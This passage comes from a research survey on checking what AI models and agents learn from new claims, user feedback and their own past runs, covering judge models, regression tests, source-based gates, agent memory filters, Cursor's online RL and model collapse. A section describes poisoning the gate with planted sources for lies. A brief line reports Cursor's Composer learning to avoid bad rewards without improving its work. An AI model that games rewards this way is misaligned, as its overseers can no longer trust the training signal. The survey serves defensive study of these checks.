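The third check is an external judge. With a perfect judge, the model learned 86% of the new facts and kept 98% of its old ones, better than any other system in the main comparison. Metales and Grabenheinrich then replaced it with a simulated judge that gave the right verdict on 60 to 90% of claims and always repeated its mistakes, so if it accepted a lie once, it accepted that lie every time.

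The model learned nearly every lie the judge approved and very few others. Contamination fell from 22.2% with the weakest judge to 5.3% with the strongest, and the formula from the first section predicts 22.2% and 4.5%. The judge's errors also kept the model from learning some true facts. It learned 60% of the new true facts with the weakest judge and 80% with the strongest.

Real judges make different kinds of errors. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, received a trusted source sentence for half of the invented people. In each run it approved about 2 of the roughly 170 lies, but it rejected about 198 of the 390 true claims, almost exactly the ones without a source. The model being trained then learned 51% of the new facts.

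Two locally run judge models, phi4 and the much smaller Llama 3.2, each evaluated about 3,300 claims. The table compares the claims that the two judges and the contradiction check let through.

| Claim | Contradiction check | phi4 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about a known fact | 24% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Lie about an invented person | 71% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| True new fact, with a source | 73% | 99% | 65% |
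| True new fact, no source | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate update, with a source | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| Legitimate update, no source | 25% | 4% | 1% |

The contradiction check doesn't use sources, so its figures are the same with or without a source. The first two rows show that both judges have low false-accept rates. The other rows show coverage, which depends almost entirely on whether a source exists and whether it contradicts what the judge already believes. The weaker judge accepted fewer lies, but it rejected a third of the true new facts that had a source.

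These rates imply that if half the true claims have sources, phi4 accepts about 43% of all true claims and Llama 3.2 about 30%, with contamination of about 2.5% and 2.2% respectively. Metales and Grabenheinrich measured contamination of 2.3% and 2.1%. Contamination is low for both gates, but it doesn't measure the true claims they reject, which are more than half of what the model should learn.

Both judges rejected most sourced updates even though their instructions said that any source given was correct. Lee and colleagues measured this tendency to override a supplied reference. GPT-5 rarely did it, so a stronger judge might accept many more updates, but Metales and Grabenheinrich did not try one. Using a larger judge may not be enough, because in some model families the larger judges overrode the reference more often than the smaller ones. Lee and colleagues also found that judges did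 this more often when the swapped reference named a famous person. They suggest training judges on cases where the right verdict contradicts what the judge believes, but they have not tested this.

### Regression tests

A gate can run regression tests on a model's knowledge, as it does on patched code. After the adapter trains on a chunk of claims, the gate questions the model about facts it already knew and restores the earlier adapter if the answers have become worse. Metales and Grabenheinrich built such a test as their main safety check.

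They used 200 known facts unrelated to the incoming claims. For each fact they measured *d*, how much of its original preference for the true version over a false one the model had lost. Learning clean data already causes some loss, so they first measured a typical upper level, *μ* = 0.446, and chose an extra loss of *δ* = 0.203 as the sign of harm. After every 25 facts the test calculates

Λ = (*δ*/*σ*²) × (sum of *d* − *n*(*μ* + *δ*/2)),

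where *n* is the number of facts tested so far and *σ*² is the variance of their losses. Λ is positive when the average loss is above 0.55, halfway between the two levels. The system discards the chunk if Λ reaches 2.77 and keeps it if Λ falls to −1.56. If all 200 facts run out first, the sign of Λ decides.

| Judge accuracy | Chunks discarded per run | Contamination without test | Contamination with test | New facts learned without test | New facts learned with test |
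|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26.3 | 22.2% | 22.0% | 60% | 46% |
| 70% | 38.3 | 15.3% | 14.7% | 67% | 40% |
| 80% | 15.3 | 9.8% | 10.2% | 71% | 63% |
| 90% | 2.0 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 80% | 79% |

The test hardly changed contamination at any level. Teaching the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has almost no effect on its answers about unrelated facts, so the test has little to detect. When the test does find damage, it doesn't identify which claim caused it, so the system throws out true and false claims together. This lowers the false-accept rate and the coverage in the same proportion, which leaves their ratio in the contamination formula unchanged. With the 70% judge, the share of lies absorbed fell by about a third (from 31% to 20%), but the share of new facts learned fell by 40%. Metales and Grabenheinrich point out that a smaller learning rate would have achieved as much.

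An earlier version of the test, without the measurement on clean data, discarded more than half the chunks even when the stream contained no lies.

A suite of questions closely related to each incoming claim might detect more lies, as the paper suggests but does not test. It would probably have the same problem as the contradiction check, because a legitimate update also changes the answers to related questions.

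Regression tests are useful for preventing forgetting. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, used one as a gate on Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same family. The model learned eight items in a row from a question-answering dataset, each through its own adapter, and the gate measured how much each new adapter damaged its answers about the earlier ones. They tried three measures of damage: the drop in correct answers, the drop in the model's confidence, and the overall change in its output probabilities. If the damage exceeded a budget, the gate searched for the largest fraction of the update that stayed within it, and rejected the update only if even a tenth of it exceeded the budget.

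When the gate allowed up to 7 points of lost accuracy, it merged 43 of 84 updates in full, shrank the other 41 and rejected none. Accuracy averaged about 5 points above the original model's at each step, a small gain given standard errors of 6 to 10 points on most steps. A tight limit on how much output probabilities could change left the model worse than if it had learned nothing. Hoy and Celik compared the gated models with the unedited original, so these figures don't show how much the gate helped compared with merging every update.

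None of their three measures depends on whether the new item is true. A false item that left the earlier answers unchanged would be learned at full strength, while a correction to an earlier item would lower the score on that item and might be learned more weakly or not at all. When Metales and Grabenheinrich used a simplified version to filter a stream that was half lies, it discarded 94 of 100 chunks.

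### Trusted sources, planted and outdated

The remaining check lets the model learn true claims that the contradiction check held back. If a trusted source contains the same value as the claim, the model learns the claim without using the judge. In the basic experiment, lies never have a matching source, so this check cannot admit one.

The table shows three versions of the gate when half the true claims have sources. It gives results for the simulated judge, set to 90% accuracy, and for phi4.

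| Gate | Updates learned | New facts learned | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated judge | 90% | 81% | 4.4% |
| Simulated judge, contradiction check | 24% | 60% | 3.2% |
| Simulated judge, contradiction check, source route | 62% | 72% | 2.4% |
| phi4 | 19% | 55% | 2.3% |
| phi4, contradiction check | 7% | 40% | 1.6% |
| phi4, contradiction check, source route | 47% | 54% | 0.9% |

The source route recovered 101 of the 192 true claims held back per run, about the share that had a source. When every claim had a source, it recovered all of them. With phi4, the full gate let the model learn more than twice as many updates as the judge alone did, with less than half the contamination. A model that learned most of the updates kept about 5 points fewer of its other old facts, a known side effect of changing facts in a model's weights.

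Two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, gave the same pattern with the same settings.

Metales and Grabenheinrich then dropped the assumption that nobody can forge a source. They planted matching sources for some of the lies about known facts and otherwise ran the experiment as before, using the simulated judge.

| Lies about known facts with a planted source | Lies admitted by the source route, per run | Contamination |
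|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 4 | 3.5% |
| 30% | 18 | 6.5% |

The simulated judge alone had a contamination of 4.1% in these runs, so the source route made the gate worse once an attacker had planted sources for 30% of the lies, which was only about 26 lies out of 171. Linear interpolation between the last two rows puts the break-even point at roughly 14%, or about a dozen lies, though the real curve may differ. With 30% planted, the model believed 29% of the lies about known facts, compared with 8% when no sources were planted.

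The strictness of real judges probably offers some protection here. The judge phi4 accepted only 30% of updates with genuine sources, and a lie with a planted source looks the same to it. For the same reason, training a judge to follow its source would make it accept more planted lies as well as more updates. To separate the two, a gate needs some way to assess the source itself.

Outdated sources reduced how many true updates the model learned. When 30% of the sourced updates came with a source that still gave the old value, the share of updates learned fell from 63% to 48%, though no lies got through. The model already believed the old values, and the stream contained no outdated claims that an outdated source would have confirmed.

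These results come from three models of at most 3 billion parameters, with three to five runs per setting. Every claim gave a single value for a single property, so the results don't cover instructions, opinions or long documents. With a perfect judge, the model recalled 86% of new facts when the question used the original wording, but 62% when it didn't. Apart from the test with screened lies, the attacker never adapted to the gate. An attacker who searched for lies that a particular judge accepts would get more of them through than these averages suggest.

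### Sorting documents by who supplied them

A system that keeps its knowledge in a searchable store can use the source even more directly. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, score each incoming item by

S = *w*₁ × reputation + *w*₂ × novelty + *w*₃ × reliability.

Reputation is the source's standing, including its past accuracy. Reliability is the source's quality tier, based on signs such as peer review. Novelty is how much the item differs from the most similar item already in the store. The weights *w* are adjustable, and reputation counted most in the experiments. Items above a threshold enter the active store, and the rest go to an archive, from which they can be restored later. When a new item replaces an old one, the old one moves to the archive and the two are linked, so the system keeps a record of what it used to hold.

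The first test used 10 correct facts from reputable sources and 40 distractors, false statements written to resemble the correct ones, from disreputable sources. Claude Sonnet 4 answered questions using the store. When the store held all 50 statements, Claude answered 13.3% of the questions correctly. The gate admitted all 10 correct facts and 2 to 4 of the distractors, which reduced contamination from 80% to between 17% and 29%, and accuracy rose to 100%.

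Zahn and Chana then varied the number of distractors per correct fact from two to eight. They compared the gate with a filter that uses Claude to score each passage retrieved from the store before answering a question. They repeated the comparison with facts from Wikipedia, claims from recent research papers, and made-up measurements of how strongly drugs bind to their targets.

| Facts | No filter, 2 distractors per fact | No filter, 8 per fact | Filter when reading, 8 per fact | Gate when writing, 8 per fact |
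|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wikipedia | 98.6% | 72.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% |
| Recent papers | 94.8% | 45.2% | 83.2% | 93.6% |
| Made-up drug data | 98.6% | 32.0% | 80.2% | 96.6% |

A filter that works at reading time can only choose among the passages that the search returned. As distractors multiply, they push the correct fact out of the search results, and the filter cannot recover it. This argument is sound, but the filter's collapse to zero comes from a single run on the synthetic facts. On the other three sets, which had three to five runs each, its performance fell but did not collapse. The gap between the gate and no gate was largest for the drug data, where Claude could not fall back on its own knowledge. The filter at reading time also needs nine model calls per question, compared with one for the gate.

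Zahn and Chana's claim that the gate works without access to the truth is correct in the narrow sense that the score doesn't use the truth of the item. But they assigned the correct facts to reputable sources and the distractors to disreputable ones, so in their tests the source nearly perfectly predicted whether an item was true. On the synthetic facts, the reliability label alone produced a store of exactly ten items and 100% accuracy. Novelty, the only signal that doesn't depend on the source, reached 58%, and it varied widely between runs.

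Another test on the Wikipedia facts was meant to answer this objection. Removing the reliability label lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 96.4%, but the score still included reputation, which followed the truth by the same construction. Removing the label also affected the store much more than the answers. With the label, the gate admitted 73 correct items and 37 false ones. Without it, the gate admitted 72 correct and 83 false, so contamination rose from 34% to 54%. Accuracy hardly changed because Claude already knew most of the answers. It had scored 85.2% even with a store that was 80% false.

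Every question in these tests also had a correct answer among the candidates. In a real store, some questions would match only a false item, and a reader without the correct fact for comparison would be much less likely to notice the error. Zahn and Chana do not report testing the gate without source information on the drug data, which would be the best place to do so because Claude had no knowledge of its own to rely on there.

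A source's record of accuracy also depends on someone having checked enough of its earlier statements to know how often it was right. The gate thus moves the checking from each claim to each source. This can save a lot of work when a few known sources supply most of the claims, but it helps little with an unknown user who reports something new. The novelty score could also count against a correction, since "the library closes at nine" resembles the stored "the library closes at eight" and so looks less novel.

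Zahn and Chana measured the effect of mistakes in good sources by putting false facts into a share of the verified sources while leaving the sources' reputations unchanged. Accuracy fell from 98% with no errors to 78% at a 5% error rate, 52% at 20% and 30% at 30%. Each setting had only 50 questions and results varied a lot between runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, a loss of 20 points at a 5% error rate is steep, and Zahn and Chana describe that rate as realistic for carefully maintained sources. They call the decline graceful, and even the worst result was far above the 0 to 6% accuracy without a gate.

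## Checking outcomes before an agent remembers what it did

An agent can get better at its work without any change to its weights by storing a record of each task and reading the records of similar tasks as examples before it starts a new one. Some agents store the whole run: the request, each action, what the agent saw after it, and the result. Others store a short lesson drawn from one or more runs, such as "confirm the date of the match before forecasting the winner". Voyager applies the same idea to code by keeping a library of tested programs.

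When an agent records how a task went, the gate has to check the outcome, for example whether the patch worked, the customer got the refund or the forecast came true. It cannot check the record against a retrieved source, because no document covers that task.

### How a wrong record spreads

*MemGuard* gives the example of a web agent that learns to edit the first row after filtering an administrator's table, which works only when the right entry is at the top. When a later table has a different order, the agent retrieves the lesson because the two tasks look alike, and edits the wrong row. If it then stores that run as well, later searches can return two bad examples instead of one.

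Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured how closely agents imitate their records. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. They tested what this does to three agents, most of the time using GPT-4o-mini. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies the type of attack in network traffic. Each started with a small store of examples and followed one of four rules for adding to it:

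- It added nothing.
- It added every run.
- It added the runs that a judge model approved (the loose filter).
- It added the runs that matched the known right answer, which stood in for a person reviewing each result (the strict filter).

The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right, with the final size of its store in brackets.

| Rule | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
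| Add nothing | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Add everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Loose filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Strict filter | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

Adding everything to memory was worse than never learning. The driving agent's success rates under the two filters were 14 points apart even though its stores were almost the same size, so the difference came from what the stores contained.

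These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong runs the judge model let through. With the loose filter, the patient-records agent got about 750 of its 2,392 tasks right but stored 1,781 new runs, so at least 1,031 of those (58%) were wrong. The same calculation gives at least 24% for driving and 26% for network attacks. The patient-records agent still nearly doubled its accuracy, perhaps because it read four examples for each question and one good example among them was often enough. The driving agent read only one example at a time, and it did worse with the loose filter than when it stored no new runs.

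Even the strict filter stores imperfect work, because a predicted path counts as a success if it is close enough to the recorded one. To measure the effect of these errors, Xiong and colleagues compared each version of the driving agent with a counterpart that retrieved the same examples, but with the recorded path in place of the agent's own. Every version began behind its counterpart. With the loose filter or no filter, the gap widened as the runs went on. With the strict filter, the agent gradually caught up and overtook its counterpart after about 2,000 runs, at the very end of the test. Only a longer test could show whether the lead lasts. Xiong and colleagues call the result surprising and note that the recorded paths are not perfect either, so the agent's own best runs may sometimes be better examples.

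Xiong and colleagues tested whether bad records can be cleaned up after storage by deleting those that the agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When the strict filter scored the results, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on patient records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the judge model scored them, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks and by 3 points on driving, as the judge that had admitted bad records also removed good ones.

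An error can also re-enter a conversation through the user, whose next question may take the assistant's wrong answer for granted. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated this route from the assistant's memory in 144 constructed conversations with two models of 7 billion parameters. At one point in each conversation, they swapped in an answer with a single false statement and passed it only to the assistant's memory, only to the program that produced the user's next question, to both, or to neither.

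The error usually faded as the conversation went on, but it lasted longer when it entered through memory. Sometimes it disappeared from the assistant's ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about it directly. Restoring a clean memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the questions removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%.

### Lessons that come back after deletion

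Suppose an operator deletes the first-row lesson. The store still contains the runs in which the agent followed it, and some of them ended well because the right entry was on top. When the agent next summarises its recent work, it may conclude that filtering puts the relevant entry first. The mistake would then return to the store as a new lesson, even though the agent didn't see the old one while writing it.

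Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Deleting a lesson doesn't change the runs it influenced or the lessons the agent has since drawn from those runs. An operator can trace these runs and later lessons if the system logs which lessons the agent was given in each run. But the log doesn't show whether a lesson influenced the run, so deleting every later lesson traced this way would remove sound ones too.

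Wang and colleagues split the chance of reproduction into three factors:

chance that a summary adds a faulty descendant = *q* × *α* × *η*.

Here *q* is the chance that the summary draws on at least one run that the agent did with a faulty lesson in view. If it does, *α* is the chance that the new lesson is faulty, and *η* is the chance that the gate then admits it. With illustrative values of 40%, 50% and 25%, one summary in twenty would add another faulty lesson this way. A gate on new lessons lowers only *η*, while keeping suspect runs out of the summaries lowers *q*.

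Wang and colleagues counted a lesson as faulty if the agent tended to do worse after reading it. They found an association between faulty lessons and faulty successors, but this does not prove that one caused the other, and they do not claim that errors must grow this way.

Their remedy is to stop storing lessons. The agent keeps its runs and their outcomes, writes a fresh lesson for each task when that seems worthwhile, and discards it afterwards. They tested this with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Success on new tasks averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that reread its old runs, 49.0% for one that stored only lessons, and 49.3% for one that stored both. When they changed only whether the agent kept its lessons, discarding them won in all four settings:

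| Model and task | Lessons stored | Lessons discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 47.3% | 54.0% |

The stronger model lost much less by keeping its lessons. The remedy also leaves errors in the stored runs, which can still mislead the agent. The agent draws only on runs marked as successes when it writes a strategy or a pattern to imitate, so it needs a dependable success signal, which the benchmarks provide but many real tasks don't. Wang and colleagues don't settle when a check could justify keeping a lesson.

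### Rerunning the task with the lesson

One way to check a lesson is to use it. *Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into an agent that forecasts real events, such as the winner of a football match. Each forecast gets a Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the agent's probabilities and what happened. If the agent gives the eventual winner of a two-team match a 70% chance, its score is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A perfect forecast scores 0.

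For each question, the agent retrieves old lessons and turns them into a short guideline for the case at hand. It then forecasts twice, once with the guideline and once without. When the result is known, each retrieved lesson's weight changes by

new weight = old weight + (score without the lessons − score with them).

Lower scores are better, so a lesson that helped is given more weight and turns up more often in later searches. All the lessons retrieved for a question get the same adjustment, so a useless lesson can gain weight alongside a good one until results on other questions distinguish them.

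The rule for new lessons is stricter. After each batch, the agent writes a candidate lesson for each of the 30% of questions it did worst on. It forecasts each question again with the candidate lesson available, and stores the lesson only if the score improves by at least 0.05.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system on 500 questions over ten weeks. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average score improved from 0.19 to 0.14 (lower is better). Another memory system, ReMem, scored 0.16. The gains were much smaller with GPT-4.1 (3.0%), GPT-5-mini (4.5%) and Qwen3-8B (3.5%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the large gain to weaker models having more room to improve, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B also began at 0.19 and barely improved.

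There is little evidence for the rerun test itself. Zhang and colleagues removed four other parts of the system one at a time, and each removal made the forecasts worse, but they did not try removing the test. The test could also pass useless lessons, because an agent's worst forecasts are partly bad luck and a second attempt will tend to score better anyway. Comparing several reruns with the lesson to several without it would separate the lesson's effect from luck.

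A lesson can also pass because it helps on the one question it came from. An agent that underrated an underdog will forecast that match better after reading "don't trust favorites", but then do worse on the next ten matches. Testing the lesson on other past questions would catch this. The changing weights catch some of these lessons later, after the agent has used them.

A worked example in Zhang and colleagues' appendix raises a further doubt, because the result seems to have leaked to the agent. The question was about a match between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh, which Cincinnati won. The search tool was supposed to hide anything published after the question closed, but the agent's search results "confirm the game conclusion", and its reasoning mentions a close 33–31 victory. The lessons in that example included advice to look for the most recent information. If other results leaked too, such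 lessons would have helped the agent find them and would have looked better than they were.

Most agents could not use this gate on most of their work. An agent can repeat a forecast without affecting anything else, but it can't refund the same customer twice to see whether a lesson helps. To repeat that kind of task, it would need a copy of the situation, as software engineers have when they rerun tests on a fresh copy of a project. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on frequent, precise feedback, and that the strict rule may delay useful lessons whose benefit is small at first.

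### Keeping the verdict with the record

*MemGuard* uses a checker that judges the run without rerunning it, and the verdict stays attached to the record for as long as the record exists. The verdict includes the run's classification as a success, a failure or uncertain, along with the checker's score, its confidence and the time of the decision.

The label affects how the system uses the record later. When the agent searches its memory, a record ranks higher if it is relevant, well scored, recent and has helped before. It ranks lower if it is out of date, conflicts with other records or got a doubtful verdict. If two records of the same situation contain different recommended actions, the system uses the labels to decide between them. Uncertain records stay provisional, meaning the agent doesn't read them as examples, much as SuperLocalMemory keeps some receipts but excludes them from learning.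 The system stores lessons from failed runs separately and presents them only as warnings. After the mistake with the table, the agent would read the warning "verify the stable row identifier" before acting.

The tests compared MemGuard with ReasoningBank, an earlier system that stores strategies drawn from successful and failed runs, and with a one-time filter that used the same checker to admit records but ignored its verdicts afterward. The table averages the results over four models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemini family. The Mind2Web column shows the share of correct steps, and the other columns show the share of completed tasks.

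| Memory | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 74.0% | 43.2% | 39.7% |
| ReasoningBank | 62.4% | 77.8% | 49.4% | 43.3% |
| One-time filter | 62.8% | 78.7% | 53.0% | 44.7% |
| MemGuard | 65.2% | 80.7% | 55.6% | 48.0% |

MemGuard did best with every model on every benchmark. The one-time filter accounted for more than half of the gain over ReasoningBank on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. It added less than a point on the command-line and software tasks, where most of the gain came from using the verdict after admission. In a separate test, removing these later uses reduced performance more than removing the admission check. On a longer stream of 2,294 software problems, MemGuard solved 2.96 points more than ReasoningBank. The gap widened towards the end, as expected if bad records build up in a store that isn't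 maintained.

The checker makes errors. On a sample of 800 decisions, its decisions matched the researchers' own reading of the run 86% of the time with one model and 83% with another. A larger test compared 51,896 decisions with the benchmarks' own results, which the checker had not been given. It approved 9.3% of failed runs, and the other figures imply that it approved about 85% of successful ones. If half the runs had failed, the contamination formula implies that about 10% of the approved runs would be failures. The later rules stopped some of the wrongly approved records, and of 60 that the researchers followed, 38 never became active.

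Random errors do less harm to MemGuard than to the one-time filter. When the researchers flipped 30% of the checker's verdicts, MemGuard lost up to 2.6 points less than the filter did. But Egashira and colleagues found that recurring errors do more damage in training than random ones. A checker that always approves the same sort of faulty run would give every record of such a run a high score, which would help those records be chosen over conflicting ones and rank higher in searches. MemGuard's researchers say their results don't guarantee protection against systematic errors.

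### A bare verdict or a correction

MemGuard has to guess whether a run succeeded. Sometimes later feedback shows whether it did, as when a customer confirms that the problem is solved or a colleague corrects the agent's work. In *Learning on the Job* (July 2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem measured how much an agent can learn from such feedback. They used a benchmark of 97 banking requests, in which a language model plays the customer and the agent has to find the bank's rules among about 700 documents. An attempt succeeds if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state.

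The agent attempted every request four times and wrote one rule after each attempt, in the form "when this happens, do that". One version of the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but not what to do instead, since it had no evidence for any alternative. Another version was also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Neither version could save anything during a conversation, so a confident mistake halfway through was never saved to memory.

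In the table, the hold rate is the chance that the agent, after handling a request correctly once, would do so again on the next attempt.

| Model | Feedback | Attempts that succeeded | Requests solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 of 97 | |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | Correction after failure | 17.0% | 32 of 97 | 65% |
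| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 of 97 | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction after failure | 39.7% | 62 of 97 | 83% |

Corrections let Mistral Large solve 22 of the 84 requests it had never solved without feedback, while a verdict alone let it solve only 5. A verdict helps the agent keep a solution it has found, but doesn't help it much to find one. Solutions that came from corrections were less stable, probably because the agent was using a rule it had been given and did not always recognise when the rule applied.

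The agents received the same requests again, so the study measured something close to remembering the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent stored general rules, that each conversation went differently, and that one model could use the other's rules. With the rules Claude had stored, Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts, a higher rate than with its own rules. But that test also used the same 97 requests.

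The first attempts are more informative. When the agent first tried the later requests, its store already held rules from most of the earlier ones. It still did about as well as an agent with no memory, succeeding on 5 of 97 requests with verdicts and 9 with corrections, compared with 6 without feedback. So the rules helped little on requests the agent had not seen. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, where each request depends on its own rule. They ran each version only once, and the memory system is their own company's product.

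Tablan and colleagues also deliberately used only correct feedback, though in practice customers sometimes say they are satisfied when they aren't, and coworkers make wrong corrections. A rule copied from a wrong correction would enter the store marked as verified, and the agent's instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken a verified rule.

### Learning from users in a commercial product

Cursor, a code editor made by the company Anysphere, updates its models' weights from its users' behaviour. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example in which Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one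 loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay silent. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day at the time, and it took Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step.

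The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures cover the same kind of use, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from showing fewer bad suggestions, which resembles what Chen and colleagues found when they trained a model on retrieved evidence.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version on a set of evaluations and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can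 release several versions a day. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster.

This is an external check, because the person who wanted something done gives the verdict. Accepting a suggestion shows that it fitted what the programmer meant to do at that moment. An edit that stays in the code is somewhat better evidence, since people usually remove code that immediately fails. Neither shows that the code is right. A user who accepts the `second_largest` function that fails on repeated numbers gives the same reward as one who accepts a correct version, and the faulty edit may stay in the project for months before anybody enters a list with a repeated maximum. Rejection is no more precise, since a programmer may turn down correct code because of its style or because they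 changed their mind.

Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's signal as noisy and say progress requires large batches. Large batches average out random errors, but not mistakes that most programmers overlook. The comparison on live users can't reveal them either, because it measures the same kind of behaviour that the rewards are based on.

The evaluations before release depend less on users' judgement. The main one, CursorBench, contains tasks from sessions by Cursor's engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), these tasks typically require changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the requests are much shorter and vaguer. The scores cover code quality and the model's conduct in a session, as well as whether the program works.

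These evaluations test each update as a whole, so an update that teaches the model a thousand good habits and one bad one will probably pass. MemGuard and Live-Evo check individual records, which would be hard to do with data on this scale. Most of Composer 2's training took place before release, on simulated coding tasks, so Cursor relies less on live learning than the pace of releases might suggest.

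Jackson and colleagues also report that Composer sometimes learned to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, and that Cursor changed the reward rules when it noticed.

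## What repeated learning through an imperfect checker leads to

At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, a deployed model would learn through its gate more than 1,700 times a year, and many of the candidates would be its own patches, proofs and task records. The contamination formula describes a single pass, so it doesn't show the cumulative effect of many.

Without a gate, the usual result is *model collapse*, a loss of quality that builds up when a model repeatedly trains on its own output. Each round copies the errors of the last one and adds new ones, because the model learns from a limited sample. Unusual material disappears early because the model rarely produces it, so the next round contains even less of it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described the effect in *Nature* in 2024, and according to *SynthSentry* (2026), researchers have since found it in image generators, code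 models and language models. In the earlier work that *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reviews, the damage grows without limit if each round's output replaces the previous data, but stays bounded if the old data are kept.

### A checker with its own estimate

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what changes when a checker filters the output before each round of learning. The paper uses linear regression, which predicts a number *y* by multiplying each input in a list *x* by a coefficient and adding up the results. The learner first estimates the coefficients from a small set of real data. It then uses this estimate to generate new data points, with random noise, and submits them to the checker. It re-estimates the coefficients from only the accepted points, and the cycle repeats.

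The checker has its own estimate of the coefficients, *θ*_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge centre. It accepts a point if

|*y* − *x*ᵀ*θ*_c| ≤ *r*‖*x*‖ + *σ*_c.

The left side is the gap between the point and the checker's prediction. On the right, ‖*x*‖ is the length of the input vector, *σ*_c allows for ordinary noise, and *r* sets the checker's *selectivity*, with a smaller *r* meaning a stricter checker. The checker's *bias* is the distance between its centre and the true coefficients, which Yi and colleagues assume is at most *r*. The learner receives only the verdicts, not the centre. A judge model that accepts answers close to its own works in much the same way.

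### One dimension, round by round

As a simple example, suppose the true value of some quantity is 1.0, and individual readings scatter around it with a standard deviation *σ* of 0.2. The checker accepts readings in a range centred on 0.9. A strict version accepts 0.7 to 1.1 and a lenient one accepts 0.5 to 1.3, so both ranges include the true value.

A learner that starts with *n*₀ real readings has an expected squared error of *σ*²/*n*₀. After one round with *n*₁ accepted readings, Yi and colleagues show that the error is approximately

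*σ*² × [*m*₂/*n*₁ + *m*₁² + (*m*₂² + *m*₁*m*₃)/*n*₀].

Here *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the mean, the variance and the third central moment (a measure of lopsidedness) of a bell curve cut off at the checker's limits. The term with *n*₁ is new sampling error, which a large batch removes. The term with *n*₀ is what remains of the learner's original error. Filtering shrinks it, because *m*₂ is always below 1, but the checker's bias adds an error of *m*₁².

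If the strict checker were centred on the truth, *m*₁ and *m*₃ would be zero and *m*₂ would be 0.29, so one round with a large batch would shrink the learner's typical error to 29% of its size. Even this ideal checker would need several rounds to bring the error close to zero. With the centre at 0.9, *m*₁² is 0.127. A learner with 100 real readings starts with a squared error of only 0.01*σ*², so the round makes its error much larger. A learner that knows less at the start can tolerate more bias and still gain from the checker.

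The next table follows the learner's estimate over several rounds, with batches so large that chance plays no part.

| Round | Start 0.6, strict | Start 0.6, lenient | Start 0.98, strict | Start 0.98, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.821 | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.877 | 0.758 | 0.907 | 0.947 |
| 5 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.922 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.906 |

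The poor learner improves until it stalls at 0.9, with its error down from 0.4 to 0.1, while the good learner's error rises from 0.02 to 0.1. Strictness changes only how quickly they reach that error.

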